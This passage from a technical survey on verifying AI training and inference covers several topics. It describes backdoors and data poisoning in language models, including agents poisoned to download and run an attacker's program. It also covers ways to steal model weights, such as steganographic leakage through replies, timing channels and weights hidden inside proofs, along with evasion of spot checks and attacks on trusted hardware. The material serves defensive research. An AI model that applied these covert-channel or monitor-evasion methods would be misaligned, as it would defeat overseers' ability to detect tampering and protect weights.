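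| What the saboteur changes | the finished model | only the random numbers |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard (for one type of network) |
| Could someone who sees a trigger make new ones? | no | yes |

A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the existence of such functions, so few people would expect this assumption to fail. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular, high-dimensional grid of points, and cryptographers use them to design encryption that should resist quantum computers. The white-box result for the other type of network depends on a different problem, finding a hidden pattern in random data.

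An outside evaluator of a secret model sees only the model's answers, so they can't inspect the weights for backdoors. By the black-box theorem, testing inputs may not reveal a backdoor either.

A complete proof of training would expose a saboteur who changed the finished model, because the final weights would no longer match the result of the declared run. It wouldn't necessarily expose the white-box backdoor, in which the saboteur runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and only replaces the random numbers with others that look just as random. A proof that covers the algorithm and the data but not the source of the random numbers would still pass verification.

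Goldwasser and colleagues describe the white-box result as a proof of concept. It covers networks in which the first layer stays random and only the output layer is trained, whereas developers of language models train all the layers. They leave open whether a backdoor of this type would survive such training. But they also prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers and further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. A customer who receives a finished model therefore can't rely on a little extra training to remove a backdoor.

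### Where the random numbers come from

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to close this gap. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together.

In a simple version of the last method, each server commits to a number and then reveals it, and the sum becomes the random number. If three servers reveal 4, 11 and 9, the sum modulo 17 is 7. As long as one server picks its number at random and keeps it secret until the others have committed, the others can't steer the result through their choice of numbers. A server that sees the other numbers first could still refuse to reveal its own if the sum is unfavorable to its operator, so the protocol needs a rule for that case.

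A company that chooses its own seed can try many and keep the one whose model it prefers, so it should commit to the data and the procedure before it receives the seed. The seed also has to determine the initial weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of this to future work, but the white-box theorem gives a reason to think it is important.

Even with trustworthy random numbers, this remedy works best when the customer decides what to train and only rents the computers. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a customer who also relies on the trainer's expertise. A laboratory that develops its own language model chooses the data, architecture and procedure itself, so outsiders face this harder problem.

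### What poisoned labels can hide

If a proof fixes the code, the initial weights and the random numbers, a saboteur can tamper only with the training data. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this restriction removes some of the saboteur's advantage.

Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the model learns the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to teach a model a rule that nobody can learn from examples.

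Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one test, a sequence was a trigger if the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models applied the rule to new sequences with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognized triggers with 85 to 93% accuracy. In another test, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models partly memorized their training examples, but both the attacker's and the defender's models did no better than chance on new sequences.

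The theorem doesn't cover how the defender gets labelled triggers. Kaneko tested an existing method that searches a model's weights for likely triggers on backdoors that activated only when several secret strings appeared together. The defender could usually learn the rule if it required up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. An outside auditor without access to the weights couldn't use this method, although the developer could. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs around a secret key instead of only labelling them.

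### How much poison a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker could poison a model by controlling much less of its training data than people used to assume. The earlier assumption was that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. At 0.1%, that would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

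Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor worked with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

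Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour to teach, and users would notice it. Souly and colleagues tested these models straight after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive the later phases that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

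The same pattern also held for a more harmful backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

### Backdoors in agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor can survive the whole training process. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. They poisoned the pretraining data and used clean data for every later phase. The backdoor made the models download and run an attacker's program.

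With poison in 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents, the results for the largest model were:

| Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking file path | 92.7% of prompts | 50.9% |
| Rare string of characters | 10.5% of prompts | 1.8% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger, because it can appear in a user's own request without the attacker doing anything. The backdoor also worked better in larger models. With the file path as the trigger, the share of prompts that led to at least one success rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model, at 4 billion parameters, is far too small to confirm this.

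With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. So the figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues shouldn't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor. A more complicated behaviour that has to survive later training seems to need many more.

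*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted earlier, during fine-tuning. The backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2%) was enough for it to succeed more than 90% of the time. The same type of preference training barely affected the backdoor in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

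One possible explanation is that both studies used preference data about harmful requests, which directly retrain a model's refusals but contain little about which commands an agent should run. If this is right, clean training mainly removes backdoors in the behaviours it covers, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't be sure the training covers that behaviour.

### Datasets with a known source

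A company can unknowingly commit to poisoned data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could place text in web-scale training data through public discussion interfaces, where anyone can post on someone else's page. They also developed a way to estimate whether such text would survive the crawling and filtering that developers do before training.

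Committing to the dataset preserves evidence of poisoning, though it doesn't remove the poison. If someone later discovers a trigger, investigators can have the company search the committed data for it, and the company can't quietly delete the poisoned documents first. Investigators could also find out which other models used the same documents.

A stronger approach is to accept only data that a trusted organization has signed. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, propose this for fields such as medicine. In their example, a doctor asks about the life expectancy of a hospital's breast cancer patients, and the answer should come from a model trained on that hospital's records. An authority signs a description of the dataset, and the company proves that the model behind the reply is tied to that dataset, without revealing the records or the weights. They report that the proof takes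 less than a second to make.

ZKPROV is this fast because it doesn't prove the training steps. Namazi and colleagues describe a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. This is weaker than proving that the company used no other data. A saboteur could train the model on the signed records and then on a few hundred poisoned examples, and the guarantee would still hold. A proof of every training step would rule this out, but it takes far more computation.

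The signature also shows only who approved the data. A hospital can use signatures to keep outsiders from adding records, which helps protect against the kind of poisoning that Graf and colleagues describe, but signatures can't guarantee that its own staff made no harmful changes. No organization could realistically vouch for every page in the trillions of tokens that developers collect from the web.

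### Tests that miss the trigger

An auditor could test the committed model instead of checking how it was trained. In the audits that Liang and colleagues propose, the company commits to the weights before it sees the test, so it can't tune the model to the questions. But if a backdoor's trigger is absent from the test, the model gives its normal answers, and the company can produce a valid proof of a good score.

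In experiments by Hu and colleagues, models with backdoors scored about as well as clean ones. The largest backdoored model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for its clean version. The finished agents never ran the attacker's command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks.

Testing more random prompts helps only if the trigger is reasonably common. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million contains it. A test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. To reach a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 3 million prompts. If the attacker uses a string that never occurs in ordinary text, no number of random prompts is likely to be enough.

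Proved evaluations are more useful once someone suspects a particular trigger. The auditor can include that trigger in the next test, and the company has to prove how the committed model responds. Other companies that trained on the same data could take the same test.

### Spot checks of replies

For tampering after the commitment, the main difficulty is the computation needed to prove every reply. Suppose an intruder alters 0.1% of a company's replies, and the company proves a random 1% of them. The chance that a given reply is both altered and proved is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one detection in n replies is therefore

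1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

The chance of catching the intruder reaches 95% at about 300,000 replies. By then, the intruder has altered about 300 replies, and the company has probably proved only about three of them. If the intruder alters just one carefully chosen reply, such as an answer to a government official, it has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

| Share of replies proved | Replies needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance that a single altered reply escapes | GPU time for proofs, relative to serving |
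|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 million | 99.9% | 0.07 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 99% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 90% | 7 |
| 100% | 3,000 | practically 0 | 72 |

The last column uses the 72× overhead that Help Net Security reports for FlashProve's proofs relative to processing prompts. Proving ten times as many replies takes ten times as much computation, but even when 10% of replies are proved, a single altered reply has a 90% chance of going undetected.

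These figures also assume that the intruder can't predict which replies the company will prove. The company therefore has to record each reply before drawing the sample, and treat a missing proof as seriously as a failed one. Otherwise an intruder could block the proofs of altered replies.

False alarms can make the result harder to interpret. The company makes proofs for 3,000 of the 300,000 replies. If one honest proof in 1,000 fails because of rounding differences or faulty chips, there will be about three false alarms. The intruder is likely to cause about three more, and someone would have to investigate all six.

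Even if the company proves every reply, detection usually comes too late to prevent harm. FlashProve takes nearly four minutes to prove a batch of requests, while a customer can read a reply immediately and an agent can run a command within seconds. To block an altered reply, the customer's software would have to wait for a valid proof before acting. That might be acceptable before a large payment or the deletion of a database, but not for every step of an agent's work. Waiting would not help if the backdoor was already in the committed weights, because the proof would pass and the software would carry out the command.

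## Threat analyses and leakage studies on weight theft

A zero-knowledge proof does not stop anyone from copying a model's weights. The prover needs the weights in readable form, so an intruder or disloyal employee who controls the proving machine can copy them. FlashProve's prover, for example, keeps them in ordinary memory. A company that runs its prover on a separate machine has to protect the weights there too.

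Zero knowledge is still useful because it lets outsiders check a model without having a copy of it. Proofs can also help against one method of theft, in which a compromised server hides the weights in its replies to customers.

### RAND's list of attack routes

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal model weights and sorts them into nine groups. The right-hand column below adds what proofs change.

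| Group | Example | What proofs change |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | exploiting a flaw in server software | can expose weights hidden in replies |
| Compromised credentials | a stolen password | nothing |
| Undermined access controls | a backdoor in the encryption | nothing |
| Bypassed security | a less protected copy of the weights | the prover may hold an extra copy, but outside verifiers need none |
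| Attacks specific to AI | reconstructing a model from its replies | nothing |
| Access to data or networks | wiretaps, or measuring a chip's emissions | proving time may leak information |
| Physical access | removing a drive | nothing |
| Supply chain | tampered software from a supplier | the prover's software is another target |
| Human intelligence | bribing or planting an employee | fewer outsiders have a copy to steal |

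RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professional hackers who make a modest effort. Level 3 adds criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations.

Adding proofs would not raise a company's security level. Level 3 requires stopping insiders such as an administrator who can read the prover's memory, which takes access controls, monitoring and isolated hardware. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and giving fewer people access. A separate prover makes this harder, though proofs can make it easier if they replace copies that outsiders would otherwise hold.

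### Fewer copies outside the company

Suppose five outside evaluators each need a copy of the weights to check a company's claims, and each site holding a copy, including the company's own, has a 2% chance of theft per year. If the risks are independent, the chance of theft from at least one of the six sites is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%. If the company instead uses zero-knowledge proofs and keeps the weights only on its servers and a separate prover, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98², or 4.0%. The real probabilities are unknown, and the difference would be larger if the evaluators' security is worse than the company's, as it may well be.

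Zero-knowledge proofs can replace a copy of the weights only for questions about what the model outputs. An evaluator who wants to study the model's intermediate values, or retrain it to see whether its safety training is easy to remove, still needs some form of access to the weights.

Outsiders can also check a computation without receiving the weights or using proofs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves a monitored facility, even in encrypted form. It can use existing AI hardware, but it depends on guards, access controls and wiring inspections. A zero-knowledge proof can be checked outside the facility, so the verifier doesn't need to help secure the facility.

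### How many proofs give away the weights

These benefits depend on the proofs revealing nothing, but each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the weights. Sable encodes the weights in columns, turning a column of 2²³ numbers into 2²⁴ encoded numbers. Any half of those are enough to recover the column, just as any two of the four encoded numbers in the toy code were enough to recover the weights (3, 5).

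Each proof reveals 153 groups of four encoded numbers from every column. There are 2²², or about 4.2 million, groups in a column, so a customer would need 13,707 proofs to see half of them if no group ever came up twice. Because the groups are random, some do repeat. After T proofs, the expected share that the customer has seen is

1 − e^(−153T/2²²),

which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. The customer can then solve a system of linear equations to recover every weight. Solberg concludes that a company that used this prover for a closed model would in effect publish it.

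At Sable's speed for 4,096-token requests, a single GPU would make 19,000 proofs in about 20 days for about $1,200. The proofs could go to different customers, who could pool them later.

A company also couldn't safely stop at, say, 18,000 proofs. Solberg's figure is the number needed to recover the weights with simple linear algebra, which doesn't use the fact that each weight is a whole number between −127 and 127. A weight therefore holds at most 8 bits of information, while each encoded number holds about 31, so about 3,800 proofs could already contain enough information to determine the weights uniquely. Finding the weights might still be impractical, but the company would be relying on the difficulty of a problem that wasn't chosen for its security.

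### Commitments that wear out

FlashProve's masked commitment prevents this kind of leak, but each batch of proofs uses up some of the commitment's randomness. According to Solberg, one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. If a company proved requests one at a time, each would presumably count as a whole batch, and the commitment would last for at most 688,127 requests.

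One GPU would take almost five years to use up this allowance, but 1,000 GPUs would take less than two days. Making a new commitment takes about 39 minutes, so renewal takes little computation. Keeping count of the proofs is harder. A verifier sees one proof at a time and can't tell how many others exist, so proofs made after the limit would presumably still pass. All the machines that share a commitment would need a common counter, and an intruder who reset it could weaken the protection without making any proof fail.

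Renewal also changes the public fingerprint, because the new commitment contains different random numbers. If an evaluator published a safety score under the old C_W, customers need evidence that the new commitment contains the same weights. The company could prove this in zero knowledge, or the evaluator could repeat the test. Song's reusable commitment would avoid the problem.

### Proving time

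Anthropic has warned that proving time could reveal information about the weights. Infobae reports that Anthropic left this risk out of scope in the current version of FlashProve.

In a mixture-of-experts model, hidden weights determine which parts of the network, called experts, process each token. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's prover processes only the parameters in use. If the prover does less work when many tokens share the same experts, a customer could send carefully chosen texts, compare the proving times, and learn something about the hidden weights.

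Copying a whole model through proving times would be very slow. If a customer could reliably distinguish 1,000 different proving times, each proof would reveal at most about 10 bits. The weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up about 1.6 trillion bits at four bits each, so copying them would take at least 160 billion proofs. Timing is more of a threat to small secrets, such as whether two services run the same model.

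Song requires that a proof's size, its arrival time and any wait in the queue not depend on secrets. A company could approximate this by releasing proofs at fixed times, for example every five minutes, even if some are ready earlier. The interval would have to be longer than the slowest proof takes, because a late proof would leak information.

### Reconstruction from ordinary replies

An outsider can also learn about a model from its normal outputs, without breaking in. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these outputs could reveal some weights of commercial models.

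Their attack used the last layer, which turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the list has only two numbers, a and b, and the layer gives three tokens the scores a, b and a + b. One prompt might produce the scores (2, 3, 5) and another (1, 4, 5). An outsider who collects enough of these will notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two. They then know that the layer takes two numbers as input and how it combines them, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

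For a real model, the attacker collects more lists of scores than the model has internal numbers and counts how many are independent. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's last layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack required a service that revealed token probabilities and let customers raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. OpenAI and Google restricted these features after learning of the attack.

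The attack recovers only one layer. The corresponding layer in Qwen2.5-32B has about 780 million weights, or 2.4% of the total. Someone who wants the model's abilities rather than its exact weights can use distillation, training another model on its plain-text replies without needing probabilities. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

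A proof doesn't hinder either method, because both use replies that the company meant to send. It could even help the copier a little, because a company that had promised a valid proof with every reply couldn't secretly switch a customer it suspected of distillation to a weaker model. Rate limits, showing fewer probabilities and account monitoring are more relevant defences.

### Hiding weights in text

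Proofs are most useful against a thief who already controls an inference server and needs to send the weights outside the company's network. Model weights are much larger than text, so a company can greatly slow the transfer by limiting how much data leaves its network. Rinberg traces this idea to a post by Ryan Greenblatt, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues report that Anthropic has adopted such upload limits.

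The weakness is that the company can't limit its replies to customers in the same way. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that today's inference servers output around 1 terabyte of tokens a day, enough to hold all the weights of a 500-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. An intruder could send weights in place of text to an accomplice posing as a customer.

The intruder can also hide data in normal text, which is harder to notice than replies full of meaningless characters. This technique is called steganography. The intruder and the accomplice agree on a secret rule that labels every token 0 or 1. At each step, the server picks a plausible token whose label matches the next bit of the data. For example, if the most likely token is labeled 0 and the second most likely is labeled 1, the server sends a 1 by choosing the second. The accomplice recovers the bits by applying the rule to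 the text, without needing the model.

At about four bytes per token, 1 terabyte of output a day is 250 billion tokens. If each token carries one hidden bit, the server can leak about 31 GB a day, or a 1-terabyte model in 32 days. This assumes that the accomplice can receive all the replies. If the accomplice receives only 1% of them, stealing the model would take almost nine years.

### Statistical detection

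Rinberg and colleagues detect data hidden in a model's replies by having a trusted verifier rerun the model with the same random seed. They find that knowing the seed usually reduces the number of plausible tokens at each step from many to one, and leaves at most three. The verifier estimates how likely rounding differences are to explain each token in the reply, and flags tokens for which that likelihood is too low.

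This also works when the prompt asks for randomness. In an informal test at temperature 0, which removes random choices, Llama 3.3 70B received 99 random numbers and a request for one more. Over ten runs, it gave only two answers, 269 and 982. If an intruder sent another number to leak part of the weights, that number would stand out.

In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, so theft would take more than 200 times as long. An intruder who could otherwise send 1 terabyte in a day would need more than six months, which gives the company time to notice the break-in by other means.

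Statistical checks can't reduce the leak to zero, because they have to accept every token that an honest server might have chosen. Floating-point results vary slightly from run to run, which shifts the boundaries between tokens in the random draw. If the random number falls very close to a boundary, an honest server could have chosen either token, so the intruder can choose between them freely. Checking more replies doesn't help, since none of these choices is wrong.

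If the accomplice knows the seed, they can leak more data by looking for replies in which many tokens fall near such boundaries. Companies that use a statistical check therefore have a reason to keep the seed secret. In Sable, customers can compute the seed themselves, but this doesn't help anyone hide data in replies, because the integer model has no boundaries that move.

### What an exact check adds

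With the integer model and a fixed seed, each prompt has exactly one correct reply, and any other token makes the proof fail. A compromised server that has to prove its reply therefore can't hide data in it. Cankaya makes the same distinction for networks in general, noting that statistical methods can limit the hidden bandwidth but can't eliminate it.

Cankaya's own method, in which the server records its batch size, also gives a clear pass or fail. But a compromised server could still choose a batch size whose rounding tips a near-tie toward a particular token. The integer model doesn't have this gap because it gives the same result at every batch size.

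To stop an intruder from hiding data in a reply, the proof has to cover every token and accept only the correct one. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, which leaves room for hidden data in the rest of the reply, and its looser whole-reply setting still leaves the intruder some choice of tokens. Song's sampled checks leave more, because a server can retry in private until a reply with 5% of its tokens wrong passes. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, each freely chosen token carries about 17 bits, so the 25 wrong tokens in a 500-token reply could hide about 54 bytes. Song says his system doesn't protect against small changes to output tokens.

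#### Spot checks against a thief

Random spot checks, which are poor at catching a single sabotaged reply, work well against a thief who has to alter a great many. Suppose an intruder uses the full capacity of every 500-token reply, about 1,075 bytes. Stealing 1 terabyte takes about 930 million replies. If the company checks one reply in a million exactly, the chance that n altered replies all escape is about

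e^(−n/1,000,000).

Based on FlashProve's measurements, proving one request in a million would add less than 0.01% to the computation. To steal even 1% of the weights, the intruder would have to alter 9.3 million replies, and the chance of doing so undetected is about 1 in 11,000. On average, the company would catch the intruder after a million altered replies, by which point the intruder would have stolen about 0.1% of the weights. Hiding less in each reply wouldn't improve these odds, because the intruder would then have to alter more replies.

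The same checks would almost never catch someone who sends a password or an encryption key, because either fits in one reply. They also require the company to serve the integer model to everyone.

The company can't rely on customers alone to check proofs, because a customer who receives the stolen data is an accomplice and won't report a failed proof. It needs its own trusted checking machine. That machine could instead rerun the integer model, which takes far less computation than generating a proof, but it would then need a copy of the weights, which it doesn't need to check a proof.

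### Other ways out of the network

A server can send information without changing any token. If it streams a reply one token at a time, it can signal a 0 by sending a token promptly and a 1 by waiting a few milliseconds. At one bit per token, this would carry as much as the steganography described above, and every proof would still pass. The rate would be lower in practice because real networks add their own delays and often group several tokens together. The server can also send the accomplice up to one bit per request by choosing whether to answer or refuse.

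*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists several leakage channels that later checks of recorded traffic can't address, including timing, analogue signals on the cable, and data hidden in the headers that network equipment uses to route messages. It proposes removing them with a gateway device on the connection to the outside. To remove the timing channel, for instance, the gateway would have to send messages at times that don't depend on when the server produced them. The gateway would not prevent an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

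Attackers can also use proofs to smuggle out weights. Limiting how much data leaves the servers slows weight theft because replies are small, but FlashProve's proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB, about 4,600 times the size of the text. Even if a company sent customers a proof for only one request in a thousand, the proofs would contain more than four times as much data as all its replies.

An intruder who controls the prover could hide weights in that space. A zero-knowledge proof needs secret random numbers, and the intruder can replace them with encrypted pieces of the weights, which look just as random, and the proof still passes. If the accomplice could recover hidden data equal to 1% of each file, sending Maverick's 200 GB of weights would take about 1.1 million proofs. If only the accomplice checks the proofs, the intruder can fill the files with weights instead of proofs, and 10,650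 files would be enough.

A company that uses proofs only to check its own servers can avoid this by having the trusted machine verify each proof, delete it, and forward only the reply. If customers need the proofs, the company could generate all the prover's random numbers from a recorded secret seed. A second trusted machine could then regenerate a random sample of proofs and compare them with the originals byte for byte, though that machine would also need the weights.

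## Comparisons with trusted hardware, re-execution and statistical checks

Other methods can check an AI computation with much less work than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust a chip maker or another party, rely on statistical evidence, or work only with open models. Trusted hardware can also protect the weights while a model is running, which proofs can't do.

### Trusted execution environments

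A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the program's memory and signs a report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the running code. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can compare this hash with the hash of a program they have inspected.

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design that uses attestation to protect weights:

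1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. The server starts a small program, the loader, in a separate virtual machine. A security chip hashes each stage of the start-up.
3. A keyserver checks the final hash and releases the decryption key only if the loader is the approved version.
4. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator, the chip that runs the model.

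The rest of the server's software can send requests to the loader but has no access to the decrypted weights, so an intruder who took over that software couldn't read them. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code.

The design doesn't yet protect against someone who can open the machine. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator aren't well established, so Anthropic relies on its cloud providers for physical security. It also relies on them to secure the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Anthropic describes the work as early research and has not committed to a product.

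A TEE can also provide integrity if the attested program signs each reply. This works with the floating-point model the company already serves, so it avoids the accuracy loss and mismatches of an integer model. Merbaum and colleagues consider TEEs fast enough to be practical but warn that their security guarantees may not always hold.

### Physical attacks in 2025

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors. They placed a device called an interposer between the memory modules and their slots and recorded the encrypted traffic. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs less than $1,000 to build. Two similar attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

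*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted data until the key changes. If a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, an attacker who learns how each looks when encrypted can read every later answer without knowing the key.

This method works best when the memory can contain only a few likely values. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 bytes of model weights have far too many possible values for such a dictionary. But an attacker can steal the weights indirectly. The researchers extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, which would let an ordinary computer pass as a TEE. A keyserver that relied on these attestations would then send that computer the key to decrypt the weights. The attack also defeats attestation for Nvidia's GPUs,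 because that attestation depends on the processor's TEE.

The makers do not plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because the company considers physical attacks out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats them as out of scope. According to The Hacker News (2025), there is no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside research, and software countermeasures are likely to be expensive. A hardware fix would require a new encryption engine inside the processor. An earlier TEE for consumer processors varied its encryption with every write, but according to *TEE Anchor*, its maker discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

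The attack requires physical access, so it is less useful to remote hackers. It is more of a problem for customers and regulators who distrust the company that owns the servers, since that company can install an interposer. A proof stays sound even if the prover tampers with all its own machines. A company could also run the prover inside a TEE. A successful physical attack might then expose the weights, but it wouldn't help anyone forge a proof.

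### Running the computation again

A checker who has the weights can run the model again and compare the results. Rerunning every reply takes about as much computation as the original service, but the checker can reduce this by rerunning only a random sample. The customer has to trust the checker, and the company has to trust the checker with the weights.

Refereed schemes reduce the trust customers need by having two servers perform the same computation. The customer assumes only that at least one server is honest. If their results differ, a referee looks for the first step on which they disagree. For example, if the computation has 1,024 steps and each server has committed to its results after every step, the referee first compares the results after step 512. If they match, the first disagreement is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first half. Ten such comparisons isolate a single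 step, which the referee recomputes.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe a refereed protocol for large models in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. They note that Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, already use a similar search to settle disputes.

The search fails if honest servers round differently, because the referee then finds a disputed step even though nobody cheated. Verde, a refereed scheme for machine learning, fixes the order of floating-point operations and uses 32-bit arithmetic. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, this produces bit-for-bit identical results on several types of Nvidia GPU.

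Optimistic verifiable training, which Srivastava and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to training. The customer accepts the trained model unless an auditor repeats the training and gets a different result. To get matching results on different GPUs, the trainer computes with extra precision, rounds, and tells the auditor which way it rounded numbers close to a rounding boundary. The auditor has to repeat the entire run to be sure of finding a deviation, so auditing a $100 million training run would cost roughly another $100 million.

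These schemes are hard to use with secret models. If the company runs both servers, it can make them return the same false answer. If an outsider runs one, the outsider needs a copy of the weights.

### Fingerprints of a computation

Statistical checks accept small rounding differences, so providers can keep their ordinary software. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint of the final internal values the model computes before scoring the possible next tokens. The fingerprint uses only the 128 largest values because smaller ones often result from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which makes them more sensitive to rounding errors.

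The provider encodes these values as a polynomial so that it doesn't have to store their positions. Suppose the two largest values are 9 at position 1 and 12 at position 4. The polynomial 8 + x gives both, so the provider stores only the coefficients 8 and 1. A checker runs the model, finds that its own largest values are at positions 1 and 4, and evaluates the polynomial there. The results should be close to the checker's values. TOPLOC stores one such polynomial for every 32 new tokens, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the values for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes with Llama-3.1-8B.

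With TOPLOC, the checker needs the weights but can process the whole reply in one pass, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it. In tests with 2,000 prompts and four models, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every run of a different model. It also detected three kinds of hidden prompt, including an instruction to praise tacos, and runs that used 16-bit arithmetic when the provider had claimed 32-bit. Honest runs passed even when the provider and checker used different GPUs.

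Even 2,000 tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.15%, which could mean 1,500 false alarms a day for a service with a million daily replies. Ong and colleagues also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point models, and they did not test whether TOPLOC detects compression of the stored attention values, another way to save money.

A provider can also have a cheaper model write the reply, then run the promised model over the finished text to make the fingerprints. Every fingerprint will match, although the promised model chose none of the words. DiFR is better suited to catching this because it compares the tokens in the reply with those that a trusted copy of the promised model would choose from the same random seed. It also requires the checker to have the weights.

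### Opening random parts of the computation

Anchuri and colleagues also propose a check for verifiers who have only a commitment to the weights. The server records every intermediate value of a run (the trace) and commits to the trace with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output value, then a random value that feeds into it, and continues back to the input. For each value on this path, the server reveals all the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. In the toy network with weights (3, 5) and input (2, 4), the verifier would receive these four numbers and check that 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

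The server does very little extra work. For Llama-2-7B on a consumer GPU, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB.

In return, the check gives a weaker guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues prove that it detects a substituted model if the two models' traces differ whenever their outputs differ substantially, and if a random path is likely to reveal the difference. They tested these conditions on two versions of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 dog photographs, with 50 random paths for each, the check always found a measurable difference. It also distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from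 the original, although their weights differed by only about 5% on average.

However, a cheating server could forge a trace instead of submitting the other model's real one. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B by adjusting the intermediate values until they led to a chosen output. None of the forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks. This is encouraging but only covers the attacks they tried.

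They also describe a way to cheat that checking a single random path will probably miss: the server changes one value in a wide layer and computes everything after it correctly. If the layer has 4,096 values, a random path includes the altered one with probability 1/4,096. A 95% chance of catching the change would require about 12,300 paths, or 42 GB of data if each path is 3.4 MB. Using this method to detect arbitrary cheating by a server running a language model remains an open problem.

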